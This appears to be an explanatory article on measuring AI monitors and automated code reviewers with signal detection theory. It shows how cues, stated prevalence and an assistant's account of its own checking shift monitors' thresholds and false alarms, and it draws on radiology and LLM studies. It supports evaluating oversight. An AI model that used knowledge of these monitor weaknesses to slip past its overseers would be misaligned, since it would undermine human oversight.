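# Cued and uncued detection in AI monitors and automated reviewers

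## Monitors, cues and the measurement of detection

Detection is cued when the observer already knows that a problem exists, what kind it is, or where it is. It is uncued when the observer's only instruction is to report whatever is wrong. Psychologists and radiologists have long studied this difference in people, and it now matters for AI systems that check the work of people or other AI systems.

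Suppose two reviewers get the same file of program code, which contains an integer overflow. This error occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space the program gives it, so the stored value wraps round to something quite different. One reviewer is told to "find any problems" and the other to "check this function for an integer overflow". If only the second reports the overflow, it may still be no better at reading code. It had far less to look through, and because it had a reason to expect an overflow, it may have reported one on weaker evidence.

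A monitor is an AI system that reads another system's actions, reasoning or output and flags problems. An automated reviewer is an AI system that checks a finished piece of work, such as code or a scientific paper, for errors. Both usually run on large language models (LLMs). Organisations adopt them because AI systems produce work much faster than people can check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this in code review, content moderation and compliance checks.

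A monitor that misses problems gives false assurance, and one that flags sound work takes up the time of the people who must check every flag. How far an organisation trusts a monitor depends largely on a test score, typically a count of how many planted errors the monitor catches in a set of items. If the test prompt named the planted error, the score measures cued detection, but in daily use the monitor may have to find errors without a cue.

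### A ladder of cues

A cue is information an observer gets, before or during inspection, about whether there may be a problem, what kind it may be, or where it may be. Cues differ in how much they reveal. Most of the radiology wordings in the table below are examples of what doctors write when they request a scan, taken from *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The entry for place describes a drawing from one of the experiments reviewed in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020). The monitor prompts are invented, and all concern the file with the overflow.

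| What the observer learns | Radiology request | Monitor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Come by ambulance" | "Report anything wrong with this file." |
| There is a problem | "Acute abdomen" | "This file contains an error. Find it." |
| How common problems are | "Health checkup" | "About one file in fifty from this source contains an error." |
| The kind of problem | "Suspect for pancreatitis" | "Check this file for integer overflows." |
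| Its place | A drawing that marks the site of pain | "Check the function that reads packet headers." |
| The full answer | "Confirmation of bowel obstruction" | "The length field in this function can wrap round to a negative number. Confirm." |

Few real instructions give the reviewer no cue about what to look for. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) used "Find vuln." as its barest prompt, and even that limits the reviewer to security flaws. Hospital imaging requests usually include a cue too. Among 1,291 emergency CT requests at one Shanghai hospital, Liu and colleagues found a working diagnosis in 97% and a specific question for the radiologist in 29%.

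A single word in a prompt can reveal that the code contains a vulnerability. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), an experiment by a company that makes code-scanning tools, the prompt was "find the vulnerability in this file", where "the" implies that there is one. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) made the same cue explicit by adding that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE".

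Telling reviewers how common problems are changes what they expect without pointing them to any particular item. A radiologist who reads "health checkup" can expect most such scans to be clean, while disease is more common among patients with symptoms. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), took this contrast as the starting point for an eye-tracking study of colon scans. Chen and colleagues gave their AI overseers less specific information of this kind, warning them in the instructions that the assistant under review is sometimes wrong.

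A cue about the kind of flaw can be broad or narrow. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) asked a model whether a snippet contained any of six weaknesses, listed by their numbers in the standard catalogue, which has over 900 entries. In their general prompts, Neef and colleagues asked for any flaw on a well-known list of the ten main web security risks, while in their specific prompts they named the one class of flaw that the code contained.

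The order of the rungs is approximate because a cue can give the kind of problem, its place, or both, as "check this function for an integer overflow" does. The ladder also covers only valid cues, meaning those that name a problem actually present, though a cue can also name one that is absent.

A reviewer at the bottom of the ladder has to choose where to look, think of what could be wrong there, judge each suspicion and decide when to stop. Knowing the kind of problem removes most of the work of thinking of what could be wrong, and knowing the place removes most of the work of choosing where to look. Both reduce target uncertainty, which is the number of different problems or places the reviewer must consider at once. At the top, the reviewer no longer has to search and only verifies whether one statement is true of one piece of code.

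Semgrep tested whether AI models could find a known bug when given different amounts of code. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the bug, which was 27 years old, in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the bug combines a missing check on a lower bound, a signed integer overflow and an attempt to use an empty memory pointer. Semgrep first gave the whole file to five other models, eight times each. In only one of the 40 runs did a model name the right function as its main finding, and in none did it describe all three parts of the bug. Semgrep then gave the models just the function that contains the bug. Claude Opus 4.6, which had missed the bug in all eight whole-file runs, now described two of the three parts in seven runs and all three in one. Apparently, it usually left out the overflow. Gemini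 3.1 Pro did not find the bug in either test.

Semgrep cited the security company AISLE, where Fort works, as an example of the strongest cue. It argued that models find the bug reliably once the prompt describes how the bug works, and that AISLE's prompts did this. Fort's account of his FreeBSD test mentions an isolated function and some background on where its inputs come from, which is a weaker cue. Both companies sell security tools, and they disagree partly about how much of the answer a prompt can contain before the model no longer counts as having found the bug.

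### Hits, false alarms, d′ and c

Any item either contains a problem or is clean, and the observer either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes:

- A **hit** is a flag on an item that contains a problem.
- A **miss** is a pass on an item that contains a problem.
- A **false alarm** is a flag on a clean item.
- A **correct rejection** is a pass on a clean item.

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of items with a problem. It is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean items. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

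Signal detection theory, a framework from the experimental study of perception, accounts for H and F together. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Problem items give more of it on average than clean items do, but the amounts vary and the two distributions overlap. The observer flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Two things then fix both rates: how far apart the distributions lie, and where the threshold stands. The first is discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"), and the second is the criterion, c:

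d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve below which that proportion lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the observer flags problem items and clean items equally often, and a larger d′ means it tells them apart better. A c of zero puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. A positive c means the observer needs more evidence before it flags an item, and a negative c means it needs less.

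Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why it helps to measure sensitivity and criterion separately. On a test of when an AI model should call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models were about equally good at distinguishing examples that required the tool from those that didn't, but they needed opposite corrections.

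The formulas fail when an observer catches everything or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at 100% and 0%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items before dividing. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies this correction to AI assessment of damaged buildings.

Fort also tested models on a second bug, in the operating system FreeBSD. He isolated the vulnerable function, and all eight models he tried found the flaw. A reader then reported that one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, also flagged the repaired version as vulnerable. Fort reran six models three times on each version. All 18 runs on the flawed code were hits, and 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code were false alarms. GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired code every time, while GPT-OSS-20b flagged it every time. Their hit rates are identical, but with the half-case correction, d′ is about 2.3 for GPT-OSS-120b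 and zero for GPT-OSS-20b. Three runs on each version of one function are too few to measure either model's ability, but they show that saying a model "found the bug" means little without its false-alarm rate.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an observer's hit rate on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. An observer strict enough to flag nothing is at the bottom left, and one lax enough to flag everything is at the top right. Guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. Better discriminability moves the curve towards the top left, whereas changing the threshold only moves the observer to another point on the same curve. The area under the curve summarises discriminability, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. A whole curve can be plotted for a monitor that gives each item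 a suspicion score, but a monitor that only answers "flag" or "pass" yields a single point.

### What a rise from 50% to 80% can mean

Suppose a monitor without a cue catches 50% of planted errors and flags 5% of clean files. With a cue, it catches 80% of the errors. The table shows two possibilities for the false-alarm rate with the cue.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
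| Uncued | 50% | 5% | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Cued, version A | 80% | 21% | 1.65 | −0.02 |
| Cued, version B | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

In version A, d′ has not moved. The monitor separates bad files from clean ones exactly as well as before and has only become readier to flag. In version B it separates them better. (The criterion falls there too, although the false-alarm rate is constant. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint moves when they draw apart.)

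In a batch of 1,000 files, 100 of which contain an error, the uncued monitor produces 50 hits and 45 false alarms. Version A produces 80 hits and 189 false alarms, which is 30 more hits and 144 more false alarms. Version B also produces 80 hits, but with the same 45 false alarms as the uncued monitor.

Version A is sometimes worth using. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the right threshold depends on how rare errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Where a miss would be disastrous, an organisation may willingly accept the extra flags. But it could have got the same result without a cue by lowering the monitor's threshold.

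Shahriar and colleagues found something close to version A when they put their "VULNERABLE" notice in front of real code. They used 435 vulnerable snippets in C and C++, each with a harmless counterpart. Under a neutral prompt, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% of the vulnerable snippets and 49% of the harmless ones. With the notice, it flagged 69% and 68%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.07 without the notice and 0.05 with it, while c drops from about −0.02 to −0.48. LLaMA 3.3 is an extreme case because it could barely tell the snippets apart even without the notice. Still, across the eight models and three types of context tested, hit rates and false-alarm rates moved by nearly equal amounts. Models also often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw.

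Context that carries no hint about the error can also shift the criterion. Chen and colleagues had five AI overseers judge restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. They varied how detailed an account the recommending assistant gave of its own checking. As the accounts grew longer, false alarms in the most susceptible overseer rose from 58% to 96%. Hit rates alone would not have shown this change, because the pooled hit rate stayed between 99.3% and 100%.

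Overall accuracy does not solve this problem, because it depends on the mix of items in the test. In the batch of 1,000, accuracy falls from about 91% without the cue to 79% in version A. If 800 of the files contained errors instead of 100, the same change would raise accuracy from 59% to 80%, with the same monitor and the same d′. *FearCaut-Qwen* warns of this effect in test sets with many positive cases.

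A single d′ figure can also mislead because the formula assumes that evidence varies equally among problem items and clean ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three small language models that answered factual questions. Equal variation would have given a slope of 1 when he plotted z(H) against z(F), but he found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. If the uncued monitor in the example had a slope of 0.6, it would need about 40% false alarms to reach 80% hits by lowering its threshold. The formula would then give a d′ of about 1.1, so the monitor would appear to discriminate less well even though its ability had not changed. Cacioli's models were rating their own answers, so his slopes may not carry over to monitors, but comparing full ROC curves avoids the problem.

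Many published comparisons of prompts do not measure a false-alarm rate. Neef and colleagues ran six models on four add-ons for the website system WordPress, each with one known flaw, and the prompts that named the class of flaw did better overall than the open-ended ones. The 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, but the team had the capacity to check only whether each report included the known flaw, and acknowledges that it lacks complete figures for true and false positives. Some models produced shorter reports under the specific prompts, but asking for only one class of flaw would shorten a report even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Naming the class may have helped the models recognise the flaws, or it may have made them readier to report that class wherever they looked. Either effect could raise the hit rate, but running the same prompts on add-ons without the named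 flaw would have distinguished between them.

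## How a cue raises the hit rate

A prompt that names a flaw can raise the hit rate in three ways. It can make the reviewer flag on weaker evidence (a lower criterion). It can shorten the list of things the reviewer has to consider (less target uncertainty). It can also change how the reviewer examines the material, for instance by making it spend longer on the right function or run a test it would otherwise have skipped. These three changes should affect false alarms differently.

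| Route | d′ for whole items | c | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower criterion | Unchanged | Falls | Rise |
| Less target uncertainty | Rises, though the evidence about any one candidate is no better | Depends on where the observer resets its threshold | Can stay level or fall |
| Changed processing | Rises, because the evidence itself improves | Depends on where the observer resets its threshold | Can stay level or fall |

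Less uncertainty and better processing are hard to tell apart because both raise d′. Semgrep's test with the OpenBSD bug, for example, cannot separate them, because giving a model one function removes all the other candidates and also lets the model spend its whole effort on the code that matters. It helps to calculate how much gain would come from having fewer candidates alone, using a method psychologists worked out decades ago.

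### The cost of watching many candidates

Tanner and his colleagues found in the 1950s that listeners detect a faint tone less often when they do not know its pitch in advance. Green and Swets set out the theory in their 1966 textbook on signal detection. In 1985 Pelli showed that many features of how people see faint patterns follow from the assumption that the observer monitors a large number of irrelevant channels along with the relevant one.

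The same model applies to a reviewer reading a file. Suppose the file has M candidates, meaning places or kinds of problem that the reviewer has to consider. Each candidate yields an amount of evidence that averages 0 if the candidate is harmless and 2 if it is a real problem, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The M amounts are independent, and a flawed file contains one real problem. The reviewer flags the file if the largest amount exceeds a threshold t.

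Write Φ(t) for the share of the normal curve that lies below t. A clean file passes only if all M candidates stay below the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is

F = 1 − Φ(t)^M

The reviewer misses a flawed file only if the M − 1 harmless candidates and the real problem all stay below it, so the hit rate is

H = 1 − Φ(t)^(M−1) × Φ(t − 2)

With a single candidate, a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms and 64% hits. If the reviewer kept that threshold with ten candidates, it would flag 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, of clean files. With a hundred candidates, it would flag 99% of them. To get back to 5% with M candidates, the reviewer has to raise the threshold t until Φ(t) equals 0.95^(1/M). For ten candidates, Φ(t) must be 0.9949, so t is 2.57. The real problem's score still averages 2, so it passes the higher threshold less than a third of the time.

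| Candidates (M) | Threshold (t) | Real problem passes t | Hit rate | d′ calculated from the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 63.9% | 63.9% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 28.5% | 31.7% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 10.0% | 14.4% | 0.58 |

The evidence about each candidate is equally good in all three rows. Without raising the false-alarm rate, a cue that narrows a hundred candidates to ten more than doubles the hit rate, and one that narrows ten to one doubles it again. A reviewer with ten candidates and no cue could also reach a 64% hit rate by lowering its threshold to about 1.91, but it would then flag about 25% of clean files.

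The hit rate exceeds the middle column because a harmless candidate sometimes passes the threshold in a file that happens to be flawed. With a hundred candidates, the reviewer flags about 14 of every 100 flawed files, but the real problem passes the threshold in only about 10 of them. In the other four or so, the reviewer has flagged something harmless, but a test that counts every flag on a flawed file as a catch would still credit it.

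In the model, a wrong cue makes the reviewer watch one candidate while the problem lies in another. The reviewer then has no evidence about the problem, so it flags the file 5% of the time, the same rate as for a clean file.

A cue helps less when the problem is easier to spot. If the evidence for a real problem averaged 5 instead of 2, the reviewer would catch about 96% of flawed files even among a hundred candidates, so a cue would add almost nothing.

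Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Candidates in one file share an author, a style and a subject, so a file that looks odd in one place may look odd everywhere. In the extreme case, where the random part of the evidence is identical for every candidate in a file, extra candidates create no extra chances of a false alarm. The threshold can stay at 1.64, and the hit rate stays at 64% however many candidates there are. Moderate correlation helps much less. If any two candidates have a correlation of one half, a reviewer with ten of them still catches only about a third of flawed files. (A cleverer reviewer could exploit the correlation by comparing candidates with each other and flagging the odd one out, which the simple rule does not do.)

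The model also assumes that adding candidates does not weaken the evidence about each one, which is doubtful for a reviewer with limited time or text. Nobody can count the candidates a language model considers when it reads a file, so the numbers show how large the effect can be but cannot predict any particular monitor's hit rate.

The model explains much of how cues affect people. Around 1980, Posner showed that people respond faster to a target at a cued place and slower to one elsewhere. Many psychologists took this as a sign that attention improves perception at the cued place. In the 1990s, Palmer and his colleagues kept the display the same and used cues to vary how many of its positions mattered. For simple targets, the loss from extra positions was close to what independent candidates would produce. Eckstein and his colleagues later showed that an observer who gives more weight to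 the likely position will show a cueing effect even if the evidence from that position is no better.

### When the cue changes the work

Some cues change how hard an observer works. In two studies by Reed and colleagues, 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of which showed abnormalities. The researchers told them beforehand that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalysed the time readers spent on the normal images, where no lesion could cut the search short. That time rose from 8–10 seconds per image when readers were told to expect 9 abnormal images to 17–18 seconds when they were told to expect 22.

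Earlier eye-tracking work on chest X-rays found longer scrutiny but no difference in accuracy, according to the abstract for Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues' study of colon scans, *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*. An observer can spend the extra time rechecking material it has already judged.

Whether more looking can help depends on why the observer missed the problem. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the eyes never landed near the nodule. In about 25%, they stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked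 for longer and still did not report it. A cue to the nodule's location could bring the eyes to it in the first group. In the last group, the radiologist had already looked there, so a cue would have to work mainly by changing the judgement.

Language models may also hold information that their answers do not use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The study compared six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions, which had been further trained into assistants. In this test, AI authorship is the problem to be detected. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and some were below it.

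Laubrock then placed labelled examples in front of each text. Two examples hardly helped, but with 16, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the summaries. The examples showed the models which features went with which label, without giving them any new ability to read. This cue to the kind of problem improved discriminability, which a change of threshold alone could not have done.

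Changing where the cue appears in the prompt could help show how it raises the hit rate. In the models Laubrock used, the internal state at each position in the text cannot draw on later positions. A cue placed after the file therefore cannot change how the model encodes the file, though it can change how the model uses that encoding when it answers. If a cue helped much more before the file than after it, the benefit would come partly from a change in the encoding.

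### Telling people how common problems are

A statement such as "one file in fifty contains an error" leaves target uncertainty where it was, but it should still move the threshold. For an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence, or the share of items that contain a problem, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 2 and a prevalence of 50%, c is zero, which gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, c rises to 2.30. The observer then flags only about 0.05% of clean items, but it also misses nine problems in ten.

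People shift in this direction too, but much less. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had untrained volunteers look for tools in cluttered, overlapping images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Brunyé and colleagues report that detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. False alarms also fell, according to Wolfe (2016) in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. When targets became very common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

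Wolfe regards the change of criterion as an important part of this prevalence effect, but not all of it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading account with two thresholds. The first is how much evidence the observer needs before calling an object a target. The second is how long the observer searches before answering that no target is present. An observer who gives up sooner has examined less of the image, so the second threshold changes the processing as well as the decision.

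Other explanations depend on human habits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that people who repeatedly respond "absent" can start to give that response too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers mentally disengage when targets are rare. Neither has an obvious counterpart in a language model that reads each item in a fresh prompt, which is one reason not to apply the human figures to AI monitors.

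Researchers have disagreed about whether the prevalence effect occurs in trained clinicians. In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curves. But by definition, that area does not change when only the criterion shifts (how readily a reader reports an abnormality), so the radiologists could still have missed more cases. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

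Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no reader reported noticing an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

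The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have made the prevalence effect smaller. The false alarm rates are harder to reconcile with a pure criterion account. The laboratory rate was 27%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. If only the threshold had changed in the clinic, false alarms should have fallen to about 10% as hits fell from 88% to 70%. They fell only to 20%, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. With 50 clean cases, that is ten false alarms instead of five, so chance may explain much of the gap. Treating 14 readers with different thresholds as one observer also lowers the calculated d′. The study is good evidence that clinicians miss more cancers when cancers are rare, but it is weaker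 evidence about the cause.

How observers learn the prevalence also matters. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience and from instructions affect search differently. Caruso and colleagues review several tasks in which people became stricter about rare targets only when they received feedback on their answers. In some tasks where people classified single objects without feedback, they became laxer as targets grew rarer and began to count borderline cases as targets. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, feedback can reverse the direction of the prevalence effect in this way when observers have no prior knowledge of the prevalence.

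Telling people how common a target is seems able to take the place of feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. The students were told before each block of images what share were blasts, and they got no feedback during the block. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the blasts. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most of the voters make. Polling several AI monitors that share a low expectation of errors could have the same problem.

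Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform that pays for labels on medical images through contests. Blast cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images participants saw came from a separate set with known answers, and they received feedback on those. The researchers set the share of blasts in this feedback set at either 20% or 50%. With 20%, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together, although the images that needed labels were the same.

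Another part of the experiment shows that changing the threshold alone can greatly reduce misses. Some participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The team corrected each person's probabilities using the images with known answers, then averaged nine judgements per image. In the condition with 20% blasts in the feedback, these averages still missed about 55% of the blasts. The team then passed the averages through a single rising curve, again fitted to known answers. A rising curve keeps the images in the same order, so it cannot improve discriminability. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%, because the judgements already separated the cells well and the cut-off had been in the wrong place.

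Remedies that only make reviewers expect more targets also increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases to the stream raised both hits and false alarms, and discriminability was no better than when two people read each image.

### Telling language models how common problems are

Laubrock ran the equivalent test on language models by adding one sentence to the prompt, stating that either about 20% or about 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. There were 72 comparisons between the low and high figures, across models, training stages, text types and the order of the two possible answers. The criterion moved in 48 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures.

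The most informative comparisons are the 14 in which no condition was saturated in this way. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, whereas d′ changed reliably in only 3, and its average change across the 14 was 0.10. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed reliably in 28, but in no consistent direction. These results are close to what the criterion route predicts, since a sentence about prevalence changed how readily the models answered "AI" but did little to help them tell the texts apart.

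Laubrock also measured whether the shift was the right size. At 20% the odds that a text comes from an AI are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, or sixteen times higher. An ideal observer would therefore multiply its odds for every text by 16, which is a shift of ln 16 = 2.77 on the logarithmic scale Laubrock used. Base models shifted by 6–51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

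The wording affected the size of the shift. When the sentence named the human share first instead of the AI share, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, which was still twice the benchmark. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in general, so part of the overshoot reflects the scale of their answers and not extra weight on the stated figure.

Deployed monitors are normally post-trained, so a careless line about prevalence in their instructions might move their threshold further than the stated prevalence justifies. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because its models were small and bad at the task. In at least half of the tests without a prevalence sentence, they gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts. A model with clear evidence may depend less on what the prompt leads it to expect.

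### Context that names no error

Chen and colleagues' experiment on restaurant recommendations is closer to real oversight. Its five AI overseers made 4,551 usable judgements on 19 tasks. When reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described, false alarms across all five overseers rose from 39% when the assistant gave no account of its checking to 60% when it gave the most thorough account. The calculated criterion, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while discriminability, d′, went from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts move the criterion and leave discriminability intact.

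However, the hit rates were so close to 100% that the data can hardly test the second half of that conclusion. At such high rates, a few extra hits change z(H) a lot. The pooled hit rate rose from 98.6% to 100%, a difference of four judgements out of 285, and without those four d′ would have fallen. The published criterion values imply that Qwen3-next-80b, the most susceptible overseer, caught every planted error both with and without the most thorough account, so the steep rise in its false alarms lowered its calculated d′ from about 2.2 to 0.7. Perhaps only its threshold dropped and its hit rate could not rise any further, or perhaps it also became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Testing this would require subtler errors, which overseers sometimes miss.

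The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little, with false alarms rising from 22% to 30% in one and from 26% to 37% in the other. The overseers' stated confidence was not always much lower when they were wrong. Qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues did improve the separation by labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described. With the most thorough account, the labels cut false alarms from 96% to 65% in Qwen3-next-80b, from 75% to 54% in MiniMax M2.5 and from 58% to 30% in Gemma 3 27B. Hit rates stayed above 94% in every condition. For Qwen3-next-80b, the calculated d′ rose from about 0.7 to 2.0. Without the labels, about 60% of the reasons that overseers gave for wrong rejections were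 that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about, a reason that disappeared with the labels. Overseers no longer had to treat every complaint as a possible complaint about the recommended restaurant, even though the labels did not identify any error.

Thoroughness still increased false alarms with the labels in place, at least in the three open-weight models. Many of the remaining wrong rejections occurred because overseers treated a requirement as broken when no review confirmed that it was met.

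### Where signal detection fits language models badly

Signal detection theory assumes that an instruction to be stricter or laxer moves the threshold without changing the evidence. Cacioli's experiments, which collected 168,000 answers, show that this assumption can fail. Two of his three models received system prompts that encouraged either liberal or cautious answering. The prompts did not produce graded changes in the threshold. The cautious prompt made the models refuse 8–11% of questions and lowered their discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25, but barely moved the threshold. An instruction such as "flag only if you are certain" may therefore make a monitor less able to distinguish real problems from harmless cases, as well as stricter.

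Cacioli also tested temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion and also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, so temperature does not adjust the criterion alone. The models gave fewer correct answers at high temperatures, so the increase did not come from greater knowledge. Temperature changes which answer the model writes, and therefore which answer it then rates. The same problem could arise for a monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because a change in the prompt can alter the reasoning that the verdict is based on.

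Values of c are also hard to compare between tests, because the formula measures c from a midpoint that shifts with how obvious the flaws are. If a monitor's threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average clean item, its c is 0.64 on a test with a d′ of 2 and 1.14 on a test with subtler flaws and a d′ of 1, although it flags the same clean items in both.

Dong and colleagues built 1,880 questions about whether a tool would improve a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to calculate how much each tool would help or harm, which gave all 44 models they tested a common scale with a fixed zero. Most models with a measurable criterion were conservative, answering "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria on opposite sides of zero, so size alone does not determine the criterion.

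A model can seem cautious partly because it favors the word "no". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, so that "no" meant the tool should be used. A model that is reluctant to act would still decline the tool, while one that only favors "no" would now choose it. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "no" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained conservative after correcting for that preference. A developer could run the same check on a monitor by asking on some trials whether the code contains a flaw and on others whether it is free of flaws.

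The models' answers also tracked the direction of the evidence much better than its strength. No model answered "yes" reliably more often for a tool that helped a lot than for one that helped a little. If monitors behave the same way, a monitor may be no more likely to flag a blatant error than a mild one it has noticed, and the smooth bell curves that d′ and c assume would describe monitors only roughly.

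Even so, the criterion can shift in practice with little change in discriminability. Dong and colleagues shifted it by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, without changing the prompt. On the tool-calling test, this raised how often Mistral-24B called the tool from 37% to 55% of cases and lowered its criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three percentage points. When they trained four models to imitate their own shifted versions, the criterion also moved, with no significant change in discriminability.

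## What clinical history does to radiologists' readings

The request that comes with a scan is the best-studied cue that experts receive in their ordinary work. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared how radiologists read images with and without the patient's clinical history, which can include symptoms, earlier illnesses and a suspected diagnosis. Radiologists usually do better with the history. The reason is less clear, because few of the experiments reported both hit rates and false-alarm rates, and some histories are enough to work out the answer without the image.

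### Reading the same images twice

In the standard experiment, a few radiologists read the same images twice, weeks or months apart, once with the clinical history and once without it. The researchers know the correct answer for each image. Since the readers and images stay the same, a difference between the two readings cannot come from better readers or easier images. Of the 20 studies in Castillo and colleagues' review, 16 used some version of this design.

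Memory can distort studies in which radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the clinical history. A radiologist who first reads an X-ray with the note "fell on left wrist" may remember the fracture when the image comes back without the note, which would hide part of the history's benefit. Many researchers therefore put the reading without the history first. But then the reading with the history always comes after practice on the same images, so researchers can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of practice. It is better to present half of the images with the history first and the other half without it first.

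Researchers leave a gap between the readings to let memories fade. In the studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from 30 minutes to six months. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found almost no evidence on how long it needs to be. Only one study in their review set out to test recall. Eight radiologists reread breast X-rays that they had reported 14 to 36 months earlier, and just one of them recognised an image, which he or she then reported incorrectly. Nobody has shown that a gap of a few weeks is as safe. (A language model that gets each file in a fresh prompt remembers nothing from its previous reading, so the same comparison needs no gap.)

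### Did discriminability rise?

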